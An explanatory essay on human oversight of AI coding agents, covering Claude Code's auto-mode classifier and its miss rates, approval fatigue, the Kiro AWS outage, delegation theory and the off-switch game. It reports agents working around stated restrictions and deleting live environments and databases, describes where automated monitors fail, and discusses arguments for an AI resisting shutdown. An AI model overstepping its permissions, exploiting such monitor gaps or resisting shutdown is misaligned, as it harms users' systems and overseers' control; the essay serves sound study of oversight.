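| Automated check ("auto mode") | Runs | The check blocks it, if it recognises the danger | Work usually continues |
| No checks | Runs | Runs | Work continues |

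The first is an approval gate and the second is control by limits. The third is mainly triggered action, since a command that meets certain conditions triggers a block.

A sandbox is safe but takes effort to maintain. The developer has to configure it for each new tool, and any task that needs the internet or the rest of the computer weakens the isolation. But a sandbox enforces its limits without relying on the agent to obey them. This matters because Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its agents had sometimes worked around stated restrictions instead of stopping.

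Claude Code originally asked users to approve every command by default, but many had opted out before the default changed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had at some point either turned off all the prompts or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). A quarter of interactive sessions started with no checks. Without an automated check, then, there would often be no check, rather than a person carefully reviewing each command.

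### How auto mode sorts actions

Auto mode puts each action into one of three tiers:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run immediately. So do actions covered by a narrow rule that the user has written, but auto mode sets aside rules broad enough to allow almost any code.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run, because the developer can inspect and undo them later.
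3. Everything else, including shell commands and changes outside the project, goes to a second AI model. This model compares the action with a list of forbidden kinds of action and with what the user asked for.

The second model doesn't see the agent's explanations, so a persuasive justification can't influence its decision. A quick filter errs towards blocking, then a slower review rechecks whatever the filter flagged. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's employees, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the review cut this to 0.4%. But adding the review also raised the share of dangerous actions missed, from 6.6% to 17%, in a separate test on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Designers face the same trade-off between misses and false alarms when they set a car's braking threshold.

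A false alarm does less harm here than in a car. The agent learns why the check blocked its action and usually needs only one more attempt to find a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve each action. If the agent is running without a user interface, the session ends because nobody is there to ask.

If each harmless action had an independent 0.4% chance of being blocked, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions on average to reach twenty blocks. In practice, false blocks probably cluster, because a task that needs a forbidden action will trigger the same block repeatedly, much as the faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 kept triggering MCAS.

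Auto mode therefore keeps user approval as a fallback. The user receives few requests, and each is more likely to matter. But a user who has been doing something else for an hour also has to work out what the agent has been doing, as the operators in Idaho did when they had to take over a plant that had been running automatically.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on three of its subscription plans from 14 August 2026. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a similar option in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, where a separate reviewing agent gives the final approval.

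### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

Anthropic supported the change with an experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

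The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed six that they blocked. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
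| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Under a consensus rule, a command would run only if both the person and the check allowed it. This rule would have blocked 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 143 for the person alone and 937 for the check alone. More than a thousand people would have had to answer prompts throughout a session to block the six commands that the check missed.

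In breast screening, a radiologist and an AI worked well together because they tended to miss different cancers. Here, the commands that the check missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. People blocked 14.6% of the commands that the check also blocked (137 of 937), but only 5.2% of those it missed (6 of 116). If their errors had been independent, people would have caught about 16 of those 116.

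Even 943 is probably too optimistic. The testers had no reason to think that anything else would check a command before it ran. People who knew that an automated check had already passed a command might review it less carefully because of automation bias.

The testers also did worse later in long sessions, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early on but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. The likely explanation is approval fatigue, in which people who approve many requests, nearly all of them harmless, stop paying attention. But people who click through prompts quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so some of the fall could reflect which testers got that far rather than a change in any one tester. Fatigue can't explain all the missed commands, because even early in a session people approved about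 five out of six dangerous ones.

### How much weight the experiment can bear

Anthropic tested its own product, and it benefits if customers let the agent run for longer. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose and may not have known what a normal command looked like in that project. A developer whose own database is at stake would probably do better than 13.6%. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, and the commands were clearly dangerous, so the commands should have been easier to catch.

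The experiment also doesn't compare how often people and auto mode stopped harmless commands, only how often they stopped dangerous ones.

The earlier test on 52 real actions is small but more realistic. The check missed about nine of them (17%), and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. That range includes the 11% that auto mode missed in the experiment. Anthropic found that the check had usually detected the danger in the actions it let through, but had wrongly classified them as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code) has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history.

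Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action, and still recommends that people review risky changes to live systems themselves. Its evidence therefore supports replacing inattentive approval with an automated check, but doesn't show that the check beats an attentive expert. Some of the 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had noticed the problem and refused.

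Evidence from real use agrees with the experiment but is weaker. Anthropic had an AI model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. However, users chose which mode to use and may have chosen differently for different work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't measure the overall risk of either mode.

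Outside testers have also examined the check. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of simulated attacks, which Anthropic used to improve the check. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7% across that set and a second one that Anthropic never saw. Trajectory Labs then made 720 attempts to mislead agents in auto mode through the material they read, and none succeeded against three Claude models. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no checks, so that result is mostly due to the models themselves.

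It is hard to judge a check by how often it blocks actions. At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions included at least one block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that auto mode is effective. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, however, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false block (1 − 0.996²⁶). If Gusto's sessions are about that long, false alarms alone could explain the figure.

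### Approving plans instead of commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

Careful reviewers could produce the 97% approval rate for commands, since an ideal reviewer would approve 99% of commands if 99% were harmless. The experiment is much better evidence of inattention, because every command in question was dangerous. The 39% figure for plans doesn't prove that people catch dangerous ones, since a developer may reject a plan because they prefer another design. A fairer comparison would plant a dangerous step in a plan and count how many people noticed.

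Still, the difference suggests that people give each request more thought when they approve plans than when they approve every command. A plan comes once, in ordinary language, when the developer is already thinking about how to do the task. A command may be the eightieth that afternoon, and judging it can require knowing which server it will reach.

Developers seem to like this too. In *Hedwig* (2026), 11 of 21 experienced users surveyed preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and another two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou et al., 2025), 48 people supervised agents through multi-step tasks and generally preferred confirming at intermediate points to confirming once at the end. These preferences don't show that the approach is safe, but people are more likely to keep using checks they can tolerate.

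Approving a plan can't fully replace checking commands. The plan may say "remove old test data", and the agent may later pick the wrong database. Dhanorkar and colleagues (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers sometimes treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do. It is safer to use the plan to agree on the approach, and to control individual commands with limits or an automated check. A plan that names its risky steps might also help the automated check, because the check's most common mistake is misjudging what the user has agreed to.

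A person who approves commands one at a time can also miss that several acceptable steps add up to something unacceptable. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen that links each request to the agent's earlier actions and shows their combined consequences. This would give the person some of the context a plan provides, while the agent is working.

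### What independent studies found

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of supervising an AI agent. Yan had no stake in any of them. The 113 participants supervised the same simulated day of an agent's work, which included 18 actions, seven of them beyond the assigned task. One group approved or refused each action. For the second group, an AI model allowed some actions and sent the rest to the participant. The third group wrote four rules in advance that allowed actions, blocked them or sent them for approval.

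The rules blocked less overreach than either of the other arrangements, according to a summary in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026). This weakens the case for using limits set in advance to solve approval fatigue. Four broad rules can't cover every way that an agent might exceed its task, and some of them required a person to decide anyway. People explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when asked at the time.

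The AI model in the second group sent participants ten actions to review, including all seven that went too far and three false alarms. Participants then made the final decision, whereas Claude Code's auto mode blocks such actions and tells the agent to look for another way. Yan's results suggest that this difference matters a great deal, because an accurate alarm achieves little if the person who receives it approves the action. The study was a simulation, though, and some participants may have been happy for the agent to do more than they had asked.

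Surveys suggest that developers check code more carefully than commands. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reviewing the code can't make up for this, because a command that deletes data or exposes a password may leave no trace in the code.

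Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than others. This may be because heavy users both hear of more incidents and grow more relaxed about approvals, rather than because learning about incidents makes people careless. The percentages are rough because the survey relied on developers' own accounts, and Wu and colleagues discarded nearly two-thirds of the 583 submissions as incomplete, rushed or suspicious.

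Developers were asked what would make them grant an agent more autonomy. Besides reliability, they wanted to be able to limit, observe or reverse the agent's actions, which came up in more than half of their answers.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since someone who has approved the same kind of request ten times may just be tired. They also want developers to be able to specify whether they are rejecting one command or the agent's whole approach, which an ordinary yes-or-no prompt doesn't allow.

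### From approving to interrupting

People change how they supervise coding agents as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by around their 750th session they do so in more than 40%. Over the same span, their interruptions rise from about 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%. These figures come from Anthropic's analysis of its own users, as reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

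This is a move from an approval gate to a veto. Someone who approves each step has little need to interrupt, so we would expect the rise in interruptions even if experienced users were no more watchful than beginners.

Many interruptions also have nothing to do with safety. The most common reason, at 32%, was to give the agent missing technical information or correct it, and another 17% came when it was slow, stuck or doing too much. The veto helps people steer the work, but these figures don't show how often it stops anything dangerous. It also works only if someone is watching, and the longest uninterrupted turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, though the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

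Agents can reduce the need for supervision by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask a question more often than people interrupted it. About a third of these pauses offered the user a choice between approaches, which is closer to partnership than to approval. Pausing protects the user only when the model detects its own uncertainty.

### The argument that oversight wears people down

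Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem goes deeper than tiresome prompts. Their slogan is "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Bainbridge's ironies of automation to AI agents as follows:

1. As agents take over the work, people lose the skill and awareness they need to oversee it.
2. Agents also produce plans, explanations and actions faster than anyone can read them, and ask for approval while the user is trying to get something else done.
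3. Tired users approve more and question less.
4. If developers then train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that discourage scrutiny. This makes the next round of oversight worse.

For coding agents, the third step has the best support, because the testers' performance fell within a single session. That decline was fatigue, however, and a break might reverse it. The first step concerns a slower loss of skill. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites one relevant experiment, by Balepur and colleagues. People who used a coding agent did better on an initial programming task but understood the code less well, and most of their advantage disappeared when they had to extend the program without the agent. The fourth step, which Mitchell and colleagues call a potential feedback loop, is plausible but mainly a prediction.

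They propose remedies of six kinds, some for the companies that build agents and some for those that use them.

| Kind of remedy | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Users record their own view before seeing the agent's, or answer a question such as what assumption their approval rests on |
| Better choice of decisions | Agents act freely within limits, and users review related actions together |
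| Monitoring of the overseer | Employers track whether reviews are getting quicker, and plant known errors to see if anyone notices |
| Training | People regularly do the work without AI, and practise spotting fluent mistakes |
| Workload | Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks |
| Role design | The overseer has the right expertise, and doesn't gain from approving |

Some of these remedies have already appeared in other fields. In PRAIM, radiologists read a mammogram before they saw any alert from the AI, which is the table's first remedy. Anthropic's experiment in effect planted a known error in each session. An employer could do the same regularly and offer a break to anyone who missed one. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could misuse the data to judge performance. Users also tend to dislike designs that make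 them think harder, even when these reduce overreliance.

They answer several objections. One is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions within a long plan. A second is that better explanations will solve the problem. They agree that tools can help, but point out that explanations can be wrong and that tired people don't read them. A third is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They respond that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on tired people's approval could make AI less aligned.

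Auto mode fits their argument in that it saves people's attention for fewer decisions, and they also propose automated checks before human review. It conflicts with their argument in that it removes people from most of the process, which gives them less practice in judging commands. That loss matters less if they weren't really judging the commands before, since a person who blocks only 5% of dangerous commands gets little practice anyway.

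### More code than people can review

Even if nobody approves individual commands, a developer usually submits the finished code as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it joins the main program. This review is also an approval gate, and faster agents make it harder for reviewers to keep up.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technical chief asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. AI accounted for only part of that increase, since the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same month and estimated that adopting and using AI multiplied output by about 1.5.

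The company's total pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |

There were 3.1 times as many pull requests, and people reviewed 68% of them, which is about 2.4 times as many as they reviewed before. The number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold (3.1 × 32% ÷ 11%). The typical reviewer commented on about three a month, as before, and approved about twice as many without comment. That looks like approval fatigue at a later stage of the work, though approval without comment may also mean that the code was fine.

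Quality didn't visibly suffer. The share of changes that developers later reversed declined slightly, and AI-written code wasn't followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden collapse in quality rather than proof that nothing got worse. Their measures can miss outages, security flaws and code that becomes hard to maintain. Less careful review may also catch fewer mistakes worth reversing. Nolan (2026) reports in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* that in December 2025 CodeRabbit found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written pull requests as in human ones. CodeRabbit sells automated code review, so it has an interest in that result.

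Gains in coding speed also lead to smaller gains in released software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code, in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. AI tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by up to 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and releases of finished software by only 30%.

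The gap is slightly smaller when agents that work alone on a task are excluded. The 180% includes them, but Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers didn't estimate their effect on releases, because these agents can't release software directly. Without them, commits rose about 140%, which is the better figure to compare with 30%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which AI's output and human effort are poor substitutes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that neither could replace the other at all. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights (the weights are invented), finished output is

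Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the amount of code and H is the human effort spent on reviewing and finishing it. The exponent comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. If X and H both start at 1, so does Y. Doubling the code raises output by only 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by no more than 26%. Past that point, the only way to produce more is to add human effort or to need less of it.

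Review is only part of that effort, which also includes testing, polishing and deciding what to build. A count of releases also doesn't measure their size, and developers might be putting more into each one. But the number of new apps has risen in most of the marketplaces the researchers examined, without any increase in total use, so there is little sign so far that customers are getting much more out of the extra code.

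The benefit of removing a human check therefore depends on which check is slowing the work. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. Those customers may already have been more active, and if reviewers are already overloaded, much of the extra work will wait for review.

### An outage at Amazon

In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, went down for 13 hours. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

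Amazon blames user error. It says someone had misconfigured a role (a set of access permissions) and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It also says the incident affected one service, which helps customers track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers contacted Amazon about it. TechTarget points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

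Both accounts could be true. The agent could have chosen a destructive action, and its permissions could have been too broad to stop it. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the agents had the same permissions as the engineers using them, with no compulsory review by a colleague. Permissions that are acceptable for an experienced engineer, who would probably hesitate before deleting a live system, may be too broad for an agent.

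Amazon then required peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. This adds approval by a second person where mistakes do the most damage. The requirement applies whether or not anyone is using AI.

Some later coverage confused this with a different set of problems. In March 2026, after several outages on Amazon's shopping site, reports suggested that Amazon had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI. Amazon calls that false. It says that only one of those incidents involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had followed bad advice the tool had taken from an outdated internal page. But Nolan reports that CNBC and the Financial Times saw internal documents that had originally named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents". According to CNBC, someone deleted that reference before the meeting where staff were due to discuss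 it.

Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using Claude Code to update a website when the agent erased the live database, which held years of course data. He wrote that a setup mistake on a new laptop had led the automation to treat the real system as safe to delete, and that he had relied too much on the agent by letting it both make and carry out the changes. He recovered the data with help from AWS. An approval prompt might have prevented the deletion if he had read it closely, but a limit that kept the agent from deleting live data would have prevented it without depending on his attention.

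## Delegation theory: how much freedom to grant an agent

A limit that keeps a coding agent from deleting a live database rarely blocks useful work, because developers hardly ever want it deleted. Most limits block useful work more often. For example, a company that lets its payment agent spend up to $5,000 will sometimes delay a legitimate bill for $6,000.

Economists have studied this trade-off since the late 1970s, mostly with human employees in mind. In their models, a principal (a boss, owner or customer) leaves a decision to an agent who knows more about the circumstances but wants something slightly different. The principal can't pay the agent to choose well and can only decide which actions to allow.

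### How tight a limit should be

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, give the example of a firm entering a new market. A local manager knows the market better than headquarters does, but prefers to invest more in order to build a bigger business. Suppose the right investment is equally likely to be any amount from zero to $1 million, and the manager always wants to invest $100,000 more than the right amount.

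Let θ be the right investment, in millions of dollars. The manager prefers to invest θ + b, where the bias b is 0.1. If the manager invests a, the firm's loss is (a − θ)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

With full freedom, the manager always overspends by b, and the loss is b², or 0.0100. If headquarters ignores the manager and fixes the amount in advance, the best choice is 0.5, and the average loss is 1/12, or 0.0833. Full freedom is therefore better for headquarters, because the manager's knowledge reduces the loss by far more than the bias adds to it.

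Headquarters can do better still with a cap, c. The manager invests θ + b as long as that is below the cap, and otherwise invests c. The expected loss is

L(c) = b²(c − b) + [(1 − c)³ + b³] / 3

The first term covers cases where the manager chooses freely, and the second covers cases where the cap binds. As c rises, the loss changes at the rate b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when c = 1 − b. For b = 0.1 the best cap is 0.9, and the loss is b² − 4b³/3, or about 0.0087.

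The same result follows without calculus. A manager who hits a cap of 0.9 reveals only that the right investment is above 0.8. The amounts between 0.8 and 1 average 0.9, so 0.9 is the best single figure for all those cases.

| Bias b | Best cap | Cases where the manager chooses freely | Loss with the cap | Loss with full freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 90% | 0.0023 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 80% | 0.0087 | 0.0100 |
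| 0.25 | 0.75 | 50% | 0.0417 | 0.0625 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 20% | 0.0747 | 0.1600 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% | 0.0833 | 0.2500 |

The cap tightens as interests diverge because a more biased manager reaches it sooner, so reaching it is weaker evidence that a large investment is justified. At b = 0.5, the manager wants to invest at least half a million even when the right amount is zero, so a cap of half a million always binds and leaves the manager no freedom. For any larger bias, headquarters should fix the amount at half a million.

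The economist Bengt Holmström began this line of work. He and his successors showed that when losses are squared and the bias is constant, a cap does at least as well as any other set of permitted amounts, or any lottery over rules, for many distributions, including this uniform one.

*Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) points out that even under the best cap, principal and agent would both prefer to exceed it in the highest cases. Here that happens whenever the right investment is above $900,000. Headquarters can't simply grant exceptions on request, because the manager would ask for one whenever the right amount was above $800,000. It would have to investigate each request, which is why companies often combine a spending limit with an approval gate for anything larger.

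Principals can sometimes avoid this by bundling decisions. In one example from the same paper, the agent makes two decisions and has a large bias towards higher amounts on both. The best rule fixes the total and lets the agent choose the split. A manager who wants more of everything has no reason to distort how a fixed budget is divided.

### When the principal doesn't know the bias

The best cap depends on b, and a cap based on a wrong guess can be worse than no cap. If headquarters assumes a bias of 0.3 and sets the cap at 0.7, but the true bias is 0.1, the loss is 0.0153, compared with 0.0100 under full freedom. If it instead underestimates the bias and sets the cap at 0.9 when the true bias is 0.5, the loss is 0.142, and headquarters would have done better to ignore the manager and fix the amount.

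If biases of 0.1 and 0.3 are equally likely, the best single cap is 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias, or about 0.78. That is slightly tighter than the cap for the average bias of 0.2, because squaring gives large biases more weight. But a cap does not stop a manager who wants to invest too little, so headquarters must at least know the direction of the bias.

Headquarters also needs to know roughly how common different circumstances are. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example, adapted here to this section's terms. The right investment is either $500,000 or $1 million, with equal probability, and the manager again wants $100,000 more. Headquarters allows only those two amounts. A manager who would like $600,000 settles for $500,000, since that is much closer than $1 million, and one who would like $1.1 million chooses $1 million. The firm gets exactly the investment it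 wants in both cases, which no cap can achieve. The gap between the options rules out the small increases that a biased manager would otherwise choose.

*Delegation without Priors* asks what headquarters should do if it knows the range of possible circumstances but not how likely each one is. It looks for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss. With b = 0.5, any fixed rule has a worst-case loss of at least 0.25, but a lottery can lower the worst expected loss to 0.1875. In this lottery, headquarters fixes the investment at 0.25 with probability one-third and otherwise lets the manager choose between 0.5 and 1.

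The best possible rule lowers the worst-case loss to about 0.166. It always offers a default amount of about 0.41, never allows anything between that and about 0.59, and sometimes allows a range of larger amounts whose ends are chosen at random. The same rule is still best if headquarters knows only that the bias is at most 0.5. For a bias of 0.1, however, the paper's formula implies that this added complexity reduces the worst-case loss by only about 0.01%.

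These results are hard to apply to AI because nobody can look up a system's bias, b. It may differ between tasks and between versions of a model. Even the rule for an unknown bias requires knowing its direction and an upper bound on its size. Delegation theory gives good reasons to loosen limits as evidence of shared aims accumulates, but that evidence has to come from other sources.

### The right to decide and deciding in practice

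Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for instance, have formal authority over a board, but the board may follow the top executives, who in turn often approve whatever their divisions propose. Similarly, the testers who approved 86% of the dangerous commands planted in Anthropic's experiment had formal authority over a coding agent but very little real authority.

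Approving without much checking can be sensible, though. In Aghion and Tirole's model, several projects look identical until someone studies them, and at least one would be a disaster. A principal who hasn't studied them would rather approve the subordinate's favourite than pick one blindly, if the principal's and subordinate's interests overlap enough.

A poorly informed principal can still benefit from the right to refuse. If one of the plausible projects would harm them, they can withhold approval until the subordinate provides checkable information that rules that project out. An approval screen for an AI agent could likewise require evidence against a specific danger, such as proof that a database is only a test copy.

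When a principal keeps formal authority, the subordinate has less incentive to do research, because the research benefits the subordinate only if nobody overrules the result. The more the principal investigates, the less effort the subordinate makes. Handing over formal authority restores that effort, but the principal must then accept choices that suit the subordinate better and has less reason to stay informed.

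Circumstances such as overload and urgency give subordinates real authority even when the principal keeps formal authority. Aghion and Tirole mention thesis examiners who get involved only once the thesis is finished and then have to accept it for lack of time. A principal in this position loses control but may gain from the subordinate's extra initiative.

They also analyse an arrangement close to a veto, which they call contingent delegation. The subordinate can start a project without approval. The principal can stop it later, but stopping it causes some loss, so the principal will do so only if the project is bad enough to justify that loss. This arrangement falls between an approval gate and full delegation, both in how much initiative it encourages and in how much control it preserves. The easier an action is to undo, the more real control a veto provides.

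A principal's power to overrule can also discourage a subordinate from sharing information. In the model, a subordinate whose interests differ widely from the principal's withholds information that would make it easier for the principal to investigate and intervene. A partnership depends on such information, so it should work best when the two sides' interests are already close.

### Should the person or the AI decide?

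Being overruled doesn't discourage software, so the worry about initiative applies mainly to the person. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model to a company with an employee and an AI. The employee can work to find out which project is best. The AI finds the company's best project with some fixed probability and otherwise learns nothing. Whoever has authority hears what the other has found and then chooses.

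If the AI decides, the employee's effort matters only when the AI finds nothing, so the employee is tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel". Employees work harder when they make the decision, but they may choose a project that suits them better than it suits the company.

The table applies the model to invented figures. The company gains 100 from its favourite project and 90 from the employee's favourite. The employee gains half as much from the company's favourite as from their own. Effort gets steadily harder, at a rate chosen so that the employee would investigate thoroughly without any AI.

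| Chance that the AI finds the best project | Company's return if the AI decides | Company's return if the employee decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no AI) | 90 | 90 |
| 50% | 72.5 | 80 |
| 80% | 83.6 | 86 |
| 95% | 95.2 | 92.4 |
| 100% | 100 | 95 |

An AI that succeeds half the time leaves the company worse off than no AI, whether the employee or the AI makes the decision, because the employee puts in less effort and the AI can't make up for it. In this example, the employee should keep the decision until the AI's success rate reaches about 88%, and the AI only becomes worth having at about 89%. These thresholds depend heavily on how much the employee's effort falls. If effort didn't respond to the AI at all, a better AI would always help.

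Athey and colleagues describe four kinds of AI that a company might want:

- A replacement AI is good enough to decide, and the company wants it to be as accurate as possible.
- An augmentation AI advises an employee who decides and whose effort hardly drops.
- An "unreliable" AI decides, but the company deliberately makes it less accurate so that the employee stays alert.
- An "antagonistic" AI suggests projects that the employee dislikes, so the employee works harder to find a better one.

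The last two make sense within the model, but a company has less wasteful ways to keep people attentive, such as planting known errors. The model's basic version also leaves out two of the main reasons for overseeing AI, because it assumes that the AI's goals exactly match the company's and that it never gives a confident wrong answer. In the life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, more than a third of the people with an automated aid followed its one wrong diagnosis. An AI that can mislead people this way needs a higher success rate than the table suggests before it should decide alone.

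### Why an AI might accept a veto

An AI with a goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal afterwards. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, work out when an AI would let a person stop it anyway. The AI in the game wants whatever benefits the person, but is unsure what that is. It has an action in mind that is worth U to the person, and it has three choices:

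1. It can act immediately, which gives the person U.
2. It can switch itself off, which gives zero.
3. It can propose the action and wait, so that the person either allows it (U) or switches the AI off (zero).

Let π(U) be the probability that the person allows an action worth U. Waiting is at least as good as the alternatives when

E[π(U) · U] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average over what the AI believes. If the person allows exactly the actions that benefit them, this always holds. Waiting is strictly better if the AI thinks that the action could turn out either good or bad. The person's veto then gives the AI useful information, because it removes only the bad cases.

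Suppose the AI thinks there is an 80% chance that its action is worth 10 and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting immediately is worth 4 on average, and waiting for a person who always judges correctly is worth 8. If the person makes the wrong call with probability p, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 8 − 12p, so the AI should accept the person's veto if the person is wrong less than a third of the time.

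If the AI is instead 99% sure that the action is good, the same calculation shows that it should accept the veto only if the person is wrong less than about 2% of the time. An AI that is completely certain should accept a veto only from someone who never makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think deferring is sometimes wrong, and give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

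If a person approves everything, asking first and acting immediately have the same value to the AI, so even a small disadvantage to waiting would give it a reason not to ask.

The main objection is that the AI's uncertainty may not last. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that an AI that can learn what people want by watching them has a better option than being switched off, which is to stay on, learn as much as possible and then act on what it has learned. In the example, learning could raise its confidence from 80% to 99%, at which point it would tolerate far fewer human mistakes. An AI that expected to learn later would also have a reason to avoid being switched off now.

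If the AI learns the right values, this does little harm, because people would rarely need to stop it. The danger is an AI whose starting assumptions lead it to the wrong values however much it observes. It would be confident in those values and would treat people's attempts to stop it as mistakes.

According to Arbital, building an AI that believes it can't learn any more from watching people would undermine the original argument, because the AI defers only if it thinks people's behaviour reveals what they want.

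A related difficulty arises when the AI knows things the person doesn't. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) cites later work showing that private information can lead even an AI with the right goals to resist being shut down. The person might stop a good action because they can't see what makes it good.

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives an AI five separate values in a strict order of priority, instead of relying on uncertainty. Deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth and limiting its impact on the world all rank above doing well at the task. No amount of task success can therefore compensate for disabling the switch. The proof covers an AI that has these priorities, so developers still have to find a way to train them into a real model.

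### Acting, asking, trusting and overseeing

Overman and Bayati extend the off-switch game from a single decision to a long series. At each step, the AI chooses whether to act alone ("play") or ask, and at the same time the person chooses whether to trust it or oversee it.

| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays | AI's action goes ahead | AI's action goes ahead |
| AI asks | AI's action goes ahead | Person can keep the action, replace it or shut the AI down |

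The person in this game therefore cannot veto the actions of an AI that doesn't ask, and so has less power than a clerk who can cancel a payment scheduled for tomorrow. Overman and Bayati chose this design to study what would make an AI ask when nobody can force it to.

Their main theorem compares two policies for the AI that are identical except in one situation, where one asks and the other plays. The person's policy stays the same. The theorem states that if playing there is at least as good for the AI as asking, it is also at least as good for the person:

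V_AI(play) ≥ V_AI(ask) implies V_H(play) ≥ V_H(ask)

Here V_AI and V_H are the total future rewards that the AI and the person can expect, with later rewards counting for less. The theorem needs two assumptions:

- The game is a "Markov potential game". This means that a single shared function, Φ, tracks both players' incentives. Whenever one player alone changes policy, that player's expected reward changes by exactly as much as Φ. The person's expected reward then equals Φ plus a remainder, U_H, that depends only on the AI's policy.
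- The "ask-burden" assumption holds. In every situation, the remainder doesn't fall when the AI switches from asking to playing, so U_H(play) ≥ U_H(ask).

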